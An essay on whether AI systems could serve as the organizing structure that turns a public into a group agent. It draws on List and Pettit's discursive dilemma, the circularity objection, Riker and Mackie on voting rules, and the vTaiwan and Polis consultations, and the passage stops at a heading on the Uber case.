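# AI systems as the structure that makes a public a collective agent

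## Group agents and why majority voting does not make one

A group agent is a group whose members have organized it to hold beliefs and goals of its own and act on them reliably. Companies, churches, trade unions, courts and states are the usual examples. A company can sign a contract in March and honour it in November, after half the board has left, and its customers treat the contract as the company's promise. The public of a country, meaning everyone who lives there, does not usually work this way. Pollsters can count its members' opinions, but nothing ensures that the combined opinions are consistent, and nobody is responsible for revising them when they conflict.

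Over roughly the past decade, programmers, researchers and governments have built software that takes in the opinions of hundreds or thousands of people and produces something short enough to act on, such as a map of where people agree or a statement that most of them would sign. The proposal discussed here goes further and would make an AI system the organizing structure of a public, meaning the roles, rules and procedures that turn members' attitudes into the group's attitudes and actions. In a company, the charter, the board and the chain of command make up this structure. For a public, the AI system would ask people questions, work out a set of positions from their answers and keep those positions consistent. The public could then hold these positions and act on them much as a company does.

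### What an agent is

Most of this debate starts from the account of group agency developed by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit 2023) introduces the idea of an agent through the example of a small robot whose one goal is to stand fallen bottles, cups and glasses upright on a table top. Its sensors scan the table, and when a bottle is lying on its side, the robot has to adjust its movements to the bottle's size, shape, distance and direction, and then lift it. The robot counts as an agent because it has a goal, forms representations of its surroundings, and reliably acts on the goal in light of those representations. Odd lighting may occasionally mislead it about where a bottle is, or it may knock a glass off the edge, but it is still an agent because it does well enough in normal conditions. A sunflower that turns with the sun is not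 an agent, since the only variation it copes with is the angle of the light.

List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* sets out three conditions for agency. An agent has states that represent how things are, has states that encode how it would like things to be, and can act on its environment on the basis of both. A person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and walks to the kitchen meets all three. List thinks many animals, some robots and many firms do too. He regards firms as literal agents because economists and political scientists explain what firms and states do with the same models of goal-directed choice that they apply to individuals, and he thinks those explanations would fail without these models. Some philosophers doubt that group agents are real in this sense, but the conditions are useful either way, because they specify what a public would have to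 be able to do to count as an agent.

A group can act together without being an agent. Pettit imagines strangers on a beach who see a child in trouble in the water and form a human chain to reach it. They share a goal and successfully carry out a plan. But nothing about the way the group is set up determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft on the sand, or if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. A lifeguard association's setup would determine this, because it has standing purposes and a procedure for working out how to pursue them in new circumstances, and both survive a change of staff.

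A one-off public consultation looks much like the chain on the beach, in that people do one thing together and then go home. To be an agent, a public would need to hold positions from one question to the next, and those positions can conflict.

### Consistent voters, inconsistent group

The seventeenth-century political philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought a group could become an agent by letting the majority speak for it. The members would vote on each matter as it came up, and everyone would follow the result. Simple arithmetic reveals a flaw in this method.

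Suppose a town has agreed to repair its roads if and only if three conditions hold: the roads are important, the weather is right for the work, and the money is available. Forty per cent of residents think all three hold. The other sixty per cent are split into three equal groups, and each group rejects a different condition.

| Share of residents | Roads important? | Weather right? | Funds available? | All three? |
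|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 20% | no | yes | yes | no |
| 20% | yes | no | yes | no |
| 20% | yes | yes | no | no |
| Total answering yes | 80% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

Each resident's views are consistent, but the views the town reaches by majority vote are not. Majorities of 80% agree that the roads are important, that the weather is right and that the money is available, but a majority of 60% denies that all three are true. A road crew that polled the town on each condition separately would start work, while a crew that asked only whether all three conditions were met would stay at home.

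This happens because the three majorities consist of different people. A separate 20% of the town rejects each condition, so each passes with 80%, but only 40% accept all three. The problem gets worse with more conditions. If there were five and a separate 15% rejected each, every condition would pass with 85%, but only a quarter of the town would think that all five held. This can happen without close votes or confused voters.

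Legal scholars noticed the pattern in the 1980s, in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, retell one of their cases. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract, which requires that there was a valid contract and that the defendant broke it. One judge thinks there was a contract but no breach, another thinks there was a breach but no valid contract, and the third accepts both. Two of the three judges therefore accept each element, but only one finds the defendant liable. In the paper's other, more extreme example, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. They agree that they should do so if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these conditions, so each condition passes two to one, but all three workers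 vote against giving up the pay rise.

Majority votes on linked questions can contradict one another even when every voter is consistent. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. It differs from the better-known problem of majority cycles, which concerns how people rank competing options.

A public cannot avoid the dilemma for long by keeping linked questions off the same ballot, because any group that keeps making decisions will eventually face a question its earlier votes have already settled. List and Pettit describe a political party that announces in January, after a majority vote, that it will cut taxes, and in June, after another, that it will spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut spending elsewhere. Unless the party is willing to borrow, its earlier votes have committed it to those cuts, and if a majority votes against them, it has made three promises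 that it cannot keep together.

### The impossibility theorem

Majority voting might just be a bad rule, with a better one waiting to be found. List and Pettit proved that the problem is much more general. They consider any aggregation procedure, meaning a rule that turns many people's opinions or votes into one collective position or a set of them. Here the inputs are yes-or-no judgments on a list of propositions, and the output is a set of judgments for the group. They ask three things of the procedure:

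- Universal domain: the procedure accepts every possible combination of members' judgments, so long as each member's own judgments are rational.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who holds which judgments. If two members swap their entire sets, the result stays the same.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on how members judge that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

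They also require the output to be as rational as the inputs. It must be complete (for each proposition on the list, the group accepts either it or its negation), consistent (the group never accepts both) and deductively closed (the group accepts whatever on the list follows from what it already accepts). The theorem is that no procedure meets all these demands, for any group of two or more people, once the list contains two separate propositions P and Q, the claim "P and Q", and the denial of that claim.

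The proof uses anonymity and systematicity, which together mean that if two propositions have the same number of supporters, the group must accept both or reject both. Suppose one person accepts both P and Q, a second accepts only P, and a third accepts only Q. Then P, Q and "not both P and Q" each have two supporters, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself by holding P and Q while denying that both are true. If it rejects them, completeness forces it to accept "P and Q", which implies P and so contradicts its rejection of P.

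The same result holds for larger odd-numbered groups. Adding one person who accepts both P and Q and another who rejects both raises each of the three counts by one, so they remain equal. For even-numbered groups, List and Pettit construct a tie between "P and Q" and its denial, which forces the group to accept both or neither.

The argument does not depend on majority voting, so it also covers two-thirds rules, unanimity rules and even rules that favour the minority. It shows that every such procedure fails for some combination of opinions, but not how often real groups hold one of those combinations. Systematicity is also a strong demand, as List and Pettit admit. Much of the later literature weakens it, but impossibility results still arise under other conditions.

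### Ways out

Groups do manage to hold consistent positions, so they must be giving something up. The town can illustrate what.

The most familiar method is premise-based voting. Residents vote on the three conditions, and their answers determine whether the repair goes ahead. List and Pettit call the general version the priority strategy, in which a group treats some propositions as prior, votes only on those and accepts whatever follows. The group's judgments are consistent as long as the chosen propositions are logically independent. The method gives up systematicity, because it does not treat the conclusion the same way as the premises. The crew starts work although 60% of residents think it should not, and in the workplace example the workers lose a pay rise that all of them voted to keep.

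Logic also does not settle which judgments should count as premises. A resident may be surer that this is the wrong month for road works than she is of anything about the town budget, and may reason backwards from the timing to a view of the budget. The town could instead vote only on the repair, but if it then rejected the repair without giving reasons, it could not tell anyone what would have to change for it to approve the repair. Pettit points out in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* that the ideal of deliberative democracy, on which citizens should settle matters by reasoning together in public, does not determine whether they should vote on the reasons or on the conclusion.

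Another method is to take questions in sequence and vote on each one only if the earlier answers leave it open. This gives whoever sets the order a good deal of power over the outcome. If the town votes on the three conditions first, its answers commit it to the repair. If it first asks whether all three conditions hold, 60% answer no. It then agrees that the roads are important and that the weather is right, so its earlier answers commit it to the view that there is no money, which 80% of residents believe is false. If the question about importance comes last instead, the town concludes that its roads are not important.

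Pettit's preferred illustration is a straw vote followed by revision. The members vote on each issue as it arises, check whether the result fits with what they have already accepted, and adopt it provisionally if it does. If it does not fit, they identify the smallest set of votes that clash and discuss which to withdraw. Earlier votes do not take priority over the latest one, as they do in the sequential method. For the town, the clashing set contains all four results, and dropping any one of them restores consistency. Residents might decide to go ahead with the repair, or they might conclude that the budget is tighter than most of them had thought. If nobody will give way, Pettit thinks they have failed as a group and may have to dissolve.

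Pettit also mentions leaving the checking to a committee, which could call for a new vote when it finds a contradiction, dictate the change, or list the consistent combinations in advance for the members to choose among. Under the last option, if the residents vote for whole packages of answers and the most popular package wins, the 40% who accept all three conditions beat three blocs of 20%, and the repair goes ahead.

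List and Pettit discuss other ways to avoid contradictory group judgments. A group can let one person or a small body decide, either always or only when a contradiction arises, which is roughly how they see company directors. This gives up anonymity, though shareholders can revolt.

Majority voting can also give consistent results if members' opinions are more orderly than universal domain assumes. Suppose an odd number of members can be lined up so that, for every proposition, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. Majority voting is then consistent, because the group ends up with the judgments of the person in the middle. Discussion may bring a group closer to such an ordering or drive its members apart, and List and Pettit do not say which is more likely. The town's members cannot be lined up this way, because each of the three blocs of dissenters would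 have to stand at an end of the line, and a line has only two ends.

The remaining serious option is to require more than a majority and accept that the group will have no position on some questions. With k propositions to decide, a threshold above (k − 1)/k guarantees consistency, because fewer than one member in k can then dissent from any accepted proposition, so at least one member must agree with everything the group accepts. The town has four propositions, so more than 75% must agree. Each of the three conditions passes with 80%, but neither the claim that all three hold nor its denial passes, so the town has no position on the only thing the road crew wants to know. If the town instead accepts whatever follows from its positions, it again repairs the roads with 40% support.

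| Procedure | Outcome | What gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the three conditions, infer the rest | Repair | The 60% who think a condition fails |
| One vote on whether all three hold | No repair | Any shared view on which condition fails |
| Questions in sequence, "all three?" first | No repair | The 80% majority on the condition that comes last |
| Vote on whole packages, largest bloc wins | Repair | The 60% who think a condition fails |
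| Threshold above 75%, no inferences | No decision | Completeness |
| Straw vote, then revision | Depends on the discussion | At least one majority view |

The opinions are identical in every row. A collective position's procedure dependence is how much it changes when a different reasonable procedure is applied to the same opinions, and for this town it is about as high as it can be. I don't expect most real questions to depend this much on the procedure, but a clear answer from any one of these procedures doesn't show whether a given question does.

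### Made, not born

According to Pettit, Hobbes's majority and his single ruler both supply a will that exists before the group adopts it. A group that revises its straw votes cannot simply adopt a will in this way, because it has to reject at least one thing that most of its members believe, and their opinions do not determine which. Its positions are therefore partly its own work, which is why Pettit says that corporate persons are "made, not born". A group becomes an agent by checking and correcting the positions it forms from its members' votes.

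Pettit names five elements of group agency. The first is purposive flexibility, the capacity to pursue goals across varied circumstances, including ones that have not arisen yet. The lifeguards have this capacity, unlike the people on the beach.

The next requirement is individual acquiescence. Ants and bees form colonies that behave like single agents through more or less automatic dispositions, but human beings have to go along with the group knowingly, though not necessarily gladly or even freely. A worker who takes a job because the alternative is starvation still acquiesces in the company's workings, just as a mountaineer who knows the risks endangers her health intentionally without wanting to. But Pettit would hardly count someone as a member if she did not foresee that her actions would contribute to what the group does. By that standard, a resident has not taken part if a program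 collects her social media posts without her knowledge.

The members also need something to acquiesce in, which they establish by what Pettit calls authorizing a voice. In the simplest case, which he takes from Hobbes, they agree to follow one spokesperson, who lays down what the group wants and believes and which members should do what about it. When the spokesperson declares that a company intends to open a second factory, the declaration makes it the company's intention, because the members have agreed to act accordingly. A pollster, by contrast, describes opinions that exist independently and can get them wrong.

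Few groups want a dictator, so most need the fourth element, constructing a voice, which means combining members' votes with a check on the whole. The discursive dilemma makes this check necessary.

The fifth element is a capacity for commitment. A person who only reports an intention and then fails to act on it can say that she misjudged her own mind or that she changed it. A group agent cannot use the first excuse, since its voice was never a report on a mind that already existed. It can give up the second by making a pledge, when being trusted is worth enough to it. Companies do this whenever they sign contracts, and the law holds them to it. Pettit thinks that the capacity comes more or less automatically once the other four elements are in place. A public that only answers polls has no such capacity, since 60% support for something this month does not commit anyone to it next month.

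### Where an AI system can enter

List suggests that one can see group agency as a special case of artificial intelligence, since a corporation is already a non-human agent that people have built. Most recent tools for building such agents rely on language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train these models on a very large collection of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, then train them further on examples and ratings of good answers so that they follow instructions. Someone with ten thousand written comments can ask such a model to summarize them, draft a statement that their writers might accept, or guess how a particular writer would vote. Some older tools use only statistics on people's votes.

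An AI system can take over one or more stages of the process, and the example of the town's roads illustrates what is at stake at each.

1. Choosing the questions. Someone has to decide whether residents answer three questions or one, and in the example that alone decides whether the crew goes out.
2. Collecting opinions. A program can interview people in their own words instead of handing them a form. It must then turn "fix them before winter, if there's money" into answers, and that comment does not disclose whether its writer thinks there is money.
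3. Writing the options. A model might propose "repair the roads as soon as the weather and the budget allow". Everybody except the 20% who think the roads unimportant could accept that. It would be a real point of agreement, and it would leave open whether to start on Monday.
4. Predicting votes. Instead of asking everyone about every option, a model can estimate how each person would vote or rank the options. Counting the estimates gives a simulated election. Sixty residents in every hundred think that some condition fails. If the model wrongly puts eleven of those sixty on the other side and makes no opposite errors, the majority flips.
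5. Combining the votes. The theorem applies to a computer exactly as it does to a clerk with a pencil. A system that returns complete, consistent and deductively closed positions for every possible set of opinions must be weighting some people above others or some propositions above others. A language model can take account of people's reasons and of how strongly they hold their views, which yes-or-no judgments leave out, and this may help in choosing which majority to override. Some majority will still have to give way.
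6. Stating the result. "The town supports road repair" and "most residents want better roads, but most also think that something stands in the way now" are both fair summaries of the same table. Whichever sentence the system prints is the one that officials and newspapers will repeat, and here Pettit's contrast between the pollster and the spokesperson applies to a machine. The sentence may describe what the residents already thought, or it may be the thing that gives the town a position at all.

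## The circularity objection: finding a public's will or making it

Suppose the town hands the whole job to an AI system. The system interviews every resident, weighs the answers and announces that the town wants its roads repaired by November. One resident objects that the town doesn't want this, but she has nothing obvious to check the announcement against. If the town had no position on its roads until the system announced one, the announcement could hardly be inaccurate.

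This is the circularity objection, the charge that nobody can hold an AI to a group's will as an independent standard if the AI created that will. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A public has no will apart from some procedure that produces one.
2. A group agent's attitudes are the ones that its procedure yields.
3. Under the proposal, the AI system is the public's procedure.
4. So anyone who checks the AI system against the public's will is checking it against its own output.

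If the argument works, then when developers promise that their system will follow the public's will, they are promising something it could not fail to do. They have also chosen the procedure that determines what that will is. The argument is valid, so any fault must lie in its premises, each of which seems to be true in some settings and false in others.

### Is there a will before the count?

*Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), by the political scientist William Riker, makes the best-known case that a public has no will for a vote to reveal. It starts from the fact that reasonable voting rules can pick different winners from the same ballots. *Democracy Defended*, Mackie's book against Riker, gives an example with 100 voters and three candidates.

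| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | C | B | A |
| 25 | B | C | A |

A wins if the seat goes to the candidate with the most first choices. If the two leaders go to a run-off instead, B drops out, B's 25 supporters turn to C, and C beats A by 60 to 40. If the rule compares the candidates in pairs, B wins, beating A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35. B also wins the Borda count, which gives two points for a first choice and one for a second: B gets 125 points, C gets 95 and A gets 80.

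The economist Kenneth Arrow had proved in 1951 that no rule avoids this kind of trouble altogether. With three or more options, no rule can always produce a consistent ranking for the group while meeting four conditions: it accepts any combination of individual rankings, puts one option above another whenever everybody does, ranks any two options using only how people rank those two, and does not simply copy one person's ranking.

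In *Can Populism Be Defended?*, Dowding (2006) separates two arguments that Riker built on Arrow's theorem. The first is that no single outcome correctly represents the voters' preferences, because the outcome depends on the voting rule as much as on the votes, and no rule is uniquely correct. A democrat could accept this, choose any decent rule, and still call its winner the people's choice. Riker's second argument is that people can manipulate all such rules, by voting insincerely or by choosing what goes on the ballot, so nobody can tell whether a given result reflects what voters sincerely want.

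Dowding illustrates manipulation with a university reception, where five people from the business school and four teetotal theologians choose one drink by Borda count. With six drinks on the list, coffee beats beer by 40 points to 25. The organizer, who wants alcohol, gets the caterer to add wine, gin, whisky and vodka. The business school ranks all of these above coffee, and beer now wins by 61 to 56. If the theologians notice the trick, they can pretend that beer is their last choice of the ten, and coffee wins again. An AI system that writes the options for a vote could skew the result in the same way, without anyone intending it, by drafting several versions of a statement that appeals to one side.

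Riker, as quoted on the economics website Econlib, concluded that government by the people's will fails "merely because it is empty". He still accepted a more limited kind of democracy, in which elections let voters remove bad officials without revealing a popular will.

As Ingham (2013) notes, the main reply challenges Riker's factual premise about these paradoxes. Mackie has developed this reply furthest. He holds that in most practical circumstances the Borda winner also wins the pairwise contests. He went through the dozen or so historical cases in which Riker's school thought somebody had manipulated an outcome through the agenda, and argued that in each case the manipulation didn't happen or the evidence for it is very weak. He adds that a manipulator needs a good idea of what voters want, so anyone who proves manipulation also shows that preferences are knowable.

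Dowding thinks this historical work is the best part of the book but doubts the theory. Mackie sees nothing irrational in breaking Arrow's requirement that a group's ranking of two options should depend only on how its members rank those two, and he favours the Borda count, which breaks it. But Borda points depend on where each person ranks a drink, not on how much they dislike it, so adding drinks to the list could leave the theologians with beer.

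These arguments leave the objection with a weaker premise than it needs. No single rule is correct, so the public has no position on some questions until somebody picks a rule. On other questions the choice of rule makes no difference. Suppose 20 of the 35 voters who put C first now put B first and C second. B then wins under all four rules, and it would be odd to credit the result to the procedure. How far a public has a will in advance depends on how much the result on the particular question varies with the procedure.

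Mackie's evidence comes from politics, and he points out that plurality voting there tends to leave only two serious candidates. A tool that collects thousands of comments and writes dozens of statements doesn't narrow the options in this way. Different voting rules may well produce different results more often with such a tool, which is a reason to apply several rules to the same votes wherever the data are public.

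A procedure can also affect the result before the votes are counted. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) point out in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that a secret ballot shields voters from pressure, while an open one makes them answerable for their votes. The same people may express different preferences under each, and neither set is clearly the real one.

The French historian Pierre Rosanvallon, in *The Decentering of Democracies*, locates the difficulty in democracy itself. He argues that elections conflate a principle that justifies government, the sovereignty of the people as a whole, with a technique for making decisions, majority rule. In lectures at the Collège de France, he called this one half of a double founding fiction, in which the majority stands for everyone and election day stands for the whole term of office. Riker thought that an idea that corresponds to nothing real should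 be abandoned. Revel and Pénigaud, who borrow the word "fiction" from Rosanvallon, think that people cannot govern themselves without such representations and should keep questioning them.

### What belongs to a group's procedure

Pettit holds that an authorized spokesperson's declaration makes a group's position. In his account, though, the declaration is only part of the procedure, which for most groups also includes a way to catch a bad result and send it back. His view therefore gives the circularity objection less support than it may seem to.

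A group's attitudes are whatever its organizing structure as a whole yields over time, and people can judge what any one part of the structure produces on one occasion against that standard. For example, a trial judge's ruling settles a case until an appeal court, which belongs to the same legal system, finds that the judge was wrong and reverses it. Similarly, a press officer can misstate company policy, because the board's minutes, the charter and existing contracts also bear on what the policy is.

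Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, describes a related circle in Pettit's theory. A collection of people becomes a group agent by starting to reason as a group, but it is hard to see how it could do so unless it were already an agent. A natural answer is that each member individually agrees to follow a procedure that does not yet speak for anybody. For a public organized by an AI system, this means that people have to agree to the arrangement by some route other than the system. If the only evidence of their consent is the system's own report, nobody has yet authorized it to speak for them.

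### When the AI is the whole procedure

Whether an AI system is the public's procedure depends on how much of that procedure it carries out. If residents write the comments, vote on the drafts and elect the council that acts on the result, a model that summarizes the comments handles only one step, and the residents and council can expose its mistakes.

The boundary is easy to cross, though. Lazar and Manuali (2024) observe in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* that summarizing becomes a decision procedure at the limit, when it reduces diverse inputs to a single output. If a town buys a summarizer to save its clerks some reading and then starts routinely following its recommendations, the town has changed its decision procedure without a vote.

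Pettit uses two cases to show that behaving like an agent is not enough to be one. The first is a marionette, whose movements may look purposeful although an outside controller steers them. The second is a system that runs on a look-up table, in which somebody has entered a response to every situation in advance. An observer might explain the behaviour of either by its beliefs and goals but would be wrong, because neither forms the attitudes that seem to guide it.

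An AI-organized public would be a marionette if an outsider could change its positions without changing its members' opinions. Suppose a supplier replaces the model that speaks for a town, and the town's position shifts to favour toll roads although the residents' opinions haven't changed. The system would still be presented as the residents' spokesperson, but the supplier would have changed the town's position. A system that interviews residents once and answers every later question from that record would resemble the look-up table. Its answers might be accurate for years, but residents could no longer change the town's position by changing their own minds.

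A group can rely on outside help without becoming a puppet. Companies use lawyers and accounting software, and many states run on constitutions whose drafters died long ago. Their members can notice when the help goes wrong, and they can undo the damage or get rid of the helper. A group of residents is much closer to being a puppet if they cannot tell that the model has changed or have no way to switch suppliers.

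### Finding, making and interpreting

A tool that turns opinions into a collective position might be doing any of three things, and each allows a different kind of mistake.

The tool might discover what the town already wants, in which case its report can be wrong, as a thermometer can be wrong about the temperature. Or it might construct the town's will, so that the town has no position until the announcement. The tool can then go wrong only by breaking its own rules, for instance by losing fifty interviews, and the circularity objection applies in full.

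The tool might instead interpret the opinions residents already hold, much as a judge interprets a vague statute. Those opinions have several fair readings, but not every reading is fair. The answers about the roads can be read as "the town supports road repair" or as "most residents think that something stands in the way", but not as "most residents think the roads unimportant". An interpretation can therefore be wrong even when there isn't a single right one.

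Revel and Pénigaud defend a version of this view. They call the output of such tools a reasonable representation of the collective will. By this they mean, first, that it responds to independent signals, so real changes in what people want will change it. Second, it offers an interpretation of what the collective wants, which citizens can use to reflect on themselves. Third, it is fallible, since it aims at something true about the collective will but is not a pure expression of it. They compare it to a compass, which gives a direction and leaves the route open. They think the output gains its legitimacy afterwards, if participants or outside observers can make sense of it and adopt it as their own.

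They also argue, for reasons of varying strength, that such tools should guide public decisions but never bind anybody. One reason is transparency. In an election, each voter determines how her own preference will count, and everyone can see that the same rule applies to everyone else. A language model weighs what people write in ways that nobody can readily inspect, so people cannot give informed consent to how their views are weighted. Another reason is accountability. Elected officials and judges answer for their decisions, whereas a model bears no responsibility and can produce a plausible justification for almost anything.

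Revel and Pénigaud add that a group agent has to take consistent positions over time and that language models cannot. This seems the weakest of their reasons, at least when applied to whole systems. Developers could store every position a system has announced and check new ones against the list, although this would not make anyone liable for those positions.

Their remaining worry is deference. If people come to believe that a system knows what they want better than they do, nobody will feel qualified to object to it. Anyone who claimed to embody perfectly what the people want could silence opponents in the name of a will that those opponents supposedly share. A visible gap between the people and whoever speaks for them lets others object that the speaker is wrong about what the people want. Lazar and Manuali take nearly the same position. They would keep language models well away from formal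 democratic decisions and use them in the informal public sphere, where people look for information, organize and hold leaders to account.

This advice has a drawback for the proposal to make a public into an agent, which Revel and Pénigaud openly accept. The members of a citizens' assembly, who may meet over several months, become a group with a common purpose and claim their recommendations as their own. People who each type their thoughts into an AI system do not form an actual group, so the result is a collective judgment but not "the judgements of a *collective agent*". An advisory statement also commits nobody, while a group agent must be able to commit itself.

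The use of AI that is easiest to defend against the circularity objection does the least to make the public an agent, and a binding system that did more would be harder to check. As a compromise, the system could in principle draft positions, and the public could bind itself to one of them by an ordinary vote, whose rules everyone understands.

### Replies to the objection

Elections also partly construct the results they report, as Mackie's example of 100 voters shows, yet few people conclude that every elected government is a fraud. A defender of these tools can fairly reply that the circularity isn't peculiar to AI, but that doesn't show it is safe. Voters know the counting rule, can demand a recount and can vote again in a few years, and these features do much to make the circularity tolerable in elections. The same defense applies to an AI system only if it has comparable features.

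Another reply is that members' opinions still constrain the output. This is true of any well-made tool, and it distinguishes such a tool from a random generator or a dictator. The constraint is much tighter in some cases than in others. With Mackie's original ballots, any of the three candidates can win, depending on the voting rule. After 20 people change their minds, only B can win.

The most useful reply in practice is that people can check a position after the system has produced it. They can endorse it or decline to, contest it, or run the same opinions through another procedure, though none of these checks is fully independent.

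Endorsement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people will often endorse several statements that support different conclusions. In the road example, 80% could sign "repair the roads as soon as the weather and the budget allow", and 60% could sign "conditions are not right for repair at present". When people endorse one statement, we learn that they find it acceptable, but very little about whether it is the best reading of the public's will. We learn more when they choose between rival statements, particularly if somebody other than the developers wrote the rivals.

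Contestation is useful only if an objection can change the result. If a comment box feeds back into the same model, that model evaluates complaints about its own output. Repetition fails in a similar way if the second procedure shares the faults of the first. Two runs of one model will tend to repeat its mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence. The same may be true of two models that different companies trained on much the same text. A hand count of a random sample of comments is slow, but its errors are likely to differ from the model's.

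### Harmless and harmful circles

Circularity is sometimes harmless. A referendum creates a town's decision, and nobody complains that the result cannot be wrong about what was decided. Similarly, saying the words of a promise creates the commitment. In both cases, people agreed beforehand to let the procedure settle the matter, and they know it does only that.

The problem arises when people take the output to show something further, such as what residents think or whether they are content, and their evidence comes from the same system. For example, a model might write a statement and then predict that 85% of residents would approve of it. If the developers cite the 85% as proof that the statement represents the town, their argument is circular, because no resident has seen the statement. The prediction would become evidence if someone showed the statement to a sample of residents and about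 85% of them approved.

Circularity can also arise more slowly, as people change their views. Residents read the announced position, assume that their neighbours agree with it and drift towards it, so the next round of interviews seems to confirm it. Some of this drift is acceptable, because people who deliberate are supposed to learn from one another. To separate conformity from learning, researchers could interview people before the announcement, along with a comparison group who never saw it.

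Five questions help to tell the harmless cases from the harmful ones:

1. Would the result have been different if the participants had held different opinions, and does it stay the same when the developers change only the model or the settings?
2. Does another reasonable procedure, run by other people on the same opinions, give roughly the same result?
3. Did people endorse the result in a count that the system did not make, with real alternatives to choose from?
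4. Can participants reject the result, and can they change the questions, the options and the rule, or replace the system?
5. What is the uptake, meaning what does the body with power to act do with the result, and who gave the result whatever force it has?

Participants' control over the questions put to them matters more as a tool's output becomes more binding. If the tool only offers advice, participants who lack that control probably come to little harm, since an official or a voter can ignore the advice. If its output binds people, they need that control before the output takes effect.

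## vTaiwan and Polis: opinion clusters and the Uber consultation

vTaiwan is a consultation process in which volunteers and officials in Taiwan collect opinions online, discuss them in broadcast meetings and pass the results to the government. It grew out of the Sunflower Movement of 2014, when protesters occupied government buildings for more than three weeks over a trade deal with China. According to MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws*, the government afterwards invited some of the activists to create a platform through which it could communicate better with young people. Jaclyn Tsai, a cabinet minister, took the idea to a hackathon held by g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a community of volunteer programmers known for building shadow versions of government websites. They built the platform and were still running it in 2018.

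*vTaiwan public participation methods* (2016) lists four steps. Organizers first collect opinions with Polis, an online tool that they publicize through Facebook advertisements and stakeholders' networks. Scholars and officials then respond to those opinions in a broadcast meeting. Next, the stakeholders meet in person, with civil society and the government facilitating together. Finally, the government, which keeps the power to decide, agrees to act on the points that reached consensus or to explain, point by point, why it cannot yet do so.

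The first subject was a new legal form for small companies. Consultation began on 1 February 2015 and the result became law on 1 May, after about 200 suggestions online and contributions from about 20 people in person.

Uber was a harder case. According to Audrey Tang, a g0v programmer who helped to run vTaiwan and later became Taiwan's digital minister, Uber's UberX service could undercut taxis because it let drivers without professional licences carry passengers in private cars, without passenger insurance and without paying taxes. Taxi drivers surrounded the transport ministry and demanded a ban. Tang concluded that the existing process would not work for Uber, because the legitimacy of that process depended on all the domestic stakeholders turning up and agreeing. The organizers instead used Polis to put the question to anyone who wanted to answer.

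### How Polis works

Polis is open-source web software that dates from 2012. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) set out its method in detail in *Polis*. Most of them work for the organizations that make the software.

An organizer writes a prompt and may add a few opening statements. Each participant then sees one short statement at a time, written by somebody else, and chooses agree, disagree or pass. Participants can add statements but cannot reply to anyone, which makes it harder to drag the conversation off topic. In its *UberX 自用車載客* consultation (the Chinese means "private cars carrying passengers"), vTaiwan asked people to begin each statement with "I feel", to express only one feeling per statement and not to ask questions. Moderators can remove abusive or irrelevant statements.

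The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, recording 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Most cells are empty because few people vote on everything. It fills each gap with the average vote on that statement and drops anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements.

A person's votes on a hundred statements can be treated as a point in a space with a hundred dimensions. Polis uses principal component analysis to reduce this space to two dimensions that can be plotted. The first is the direction in which people's votes vary most, and the second is the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation. People who cast few votes land near the centre because averages stand in for their missing votes, so the software multiplies their distance from the centre by the square root of C/P, where C is the number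 of statements and P the number they voted on. This doubles the distance for someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements.

Polis then groups the people on this map using k-means clustering, which assigns each person to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the middle of the people assigned to it, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The software tries two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number that best separates people from those outside their own group. Because it never tries a single group, even a public with no real division would appear on the map as at least two groups.

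None of these calculations use the text of the statements, so Polis worked in Chinese without any changes. Tang said in SayIt's *Interview with Yu Shan Tseng* (2018) that Polis is "really handy automation" and not AI in the sense of deep learning, and that its makers called it AI-powered for marketing. Anyone with the vote data can redo the calculations, which is not true of tools that rely on a language model's judgment.

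### The consensus score

After grouping participants, Polis scores each statement by its support across all the groups. For each group, it estimates the chance that a member agrees as (number who agreed + 1) / (number who voted + 2). The added numbers prevent a single vote from producing an estimate of 0% or 100%. Polis then multiplies the groups' estimates together. This is an example of bridging, which means favouring statements endorsed by people who otherwise disagree.

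Suppose 100 people fall into a cluster of 80 and a cluster of 20, and everyone votes on two statements.

| Statement | Agree in large cluster | Agree in small cluster | Agree overall | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 76% | 73/82 × 5/22 ≈ 0.20 |
| B | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 70% | 57/82 × 15/22 ≈ 0.47 |

A wins a majority vote, but B's consensus score is more than twice A's. *Group Informed Consensus*, by the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, explains that the score is meant to counter the "tyranny of the majority" by letting even a small group keep a statement's score down if its members are united against it.

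The score does this by making some votes count for more than others. One more agreement raises the small cluster's rate by 4.5 percentage points but the large cluster's by only 1.2. A person's cluster depends on her votes on all the other statements, so those votes also affect how much her vote on A counts. Polis therefore breaks List and Pettit's systematicity condition, as premise-based voting does. Unlike premise-based voting, it doesn't ensure consistent positions, because its calculations don't check whether popular statements contradict each other.

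The result also depends on how the software divides people into clusters. If all 100 people counted as a single group, A would again score higher, at 0.75 to B's 0.70. The nonprofit warns that the score can vary significantly with the chosen groups, and The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* says there is no one "right way" to find them.

Newer versions of Polis also influence which statements people vote on, favouring those that are new, attract agreement or help to place people on the map. A statement that does badly with its first few voters then reaches fewer people. The Uber conversation took place before Polis had this feature.

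### What people said about Uber

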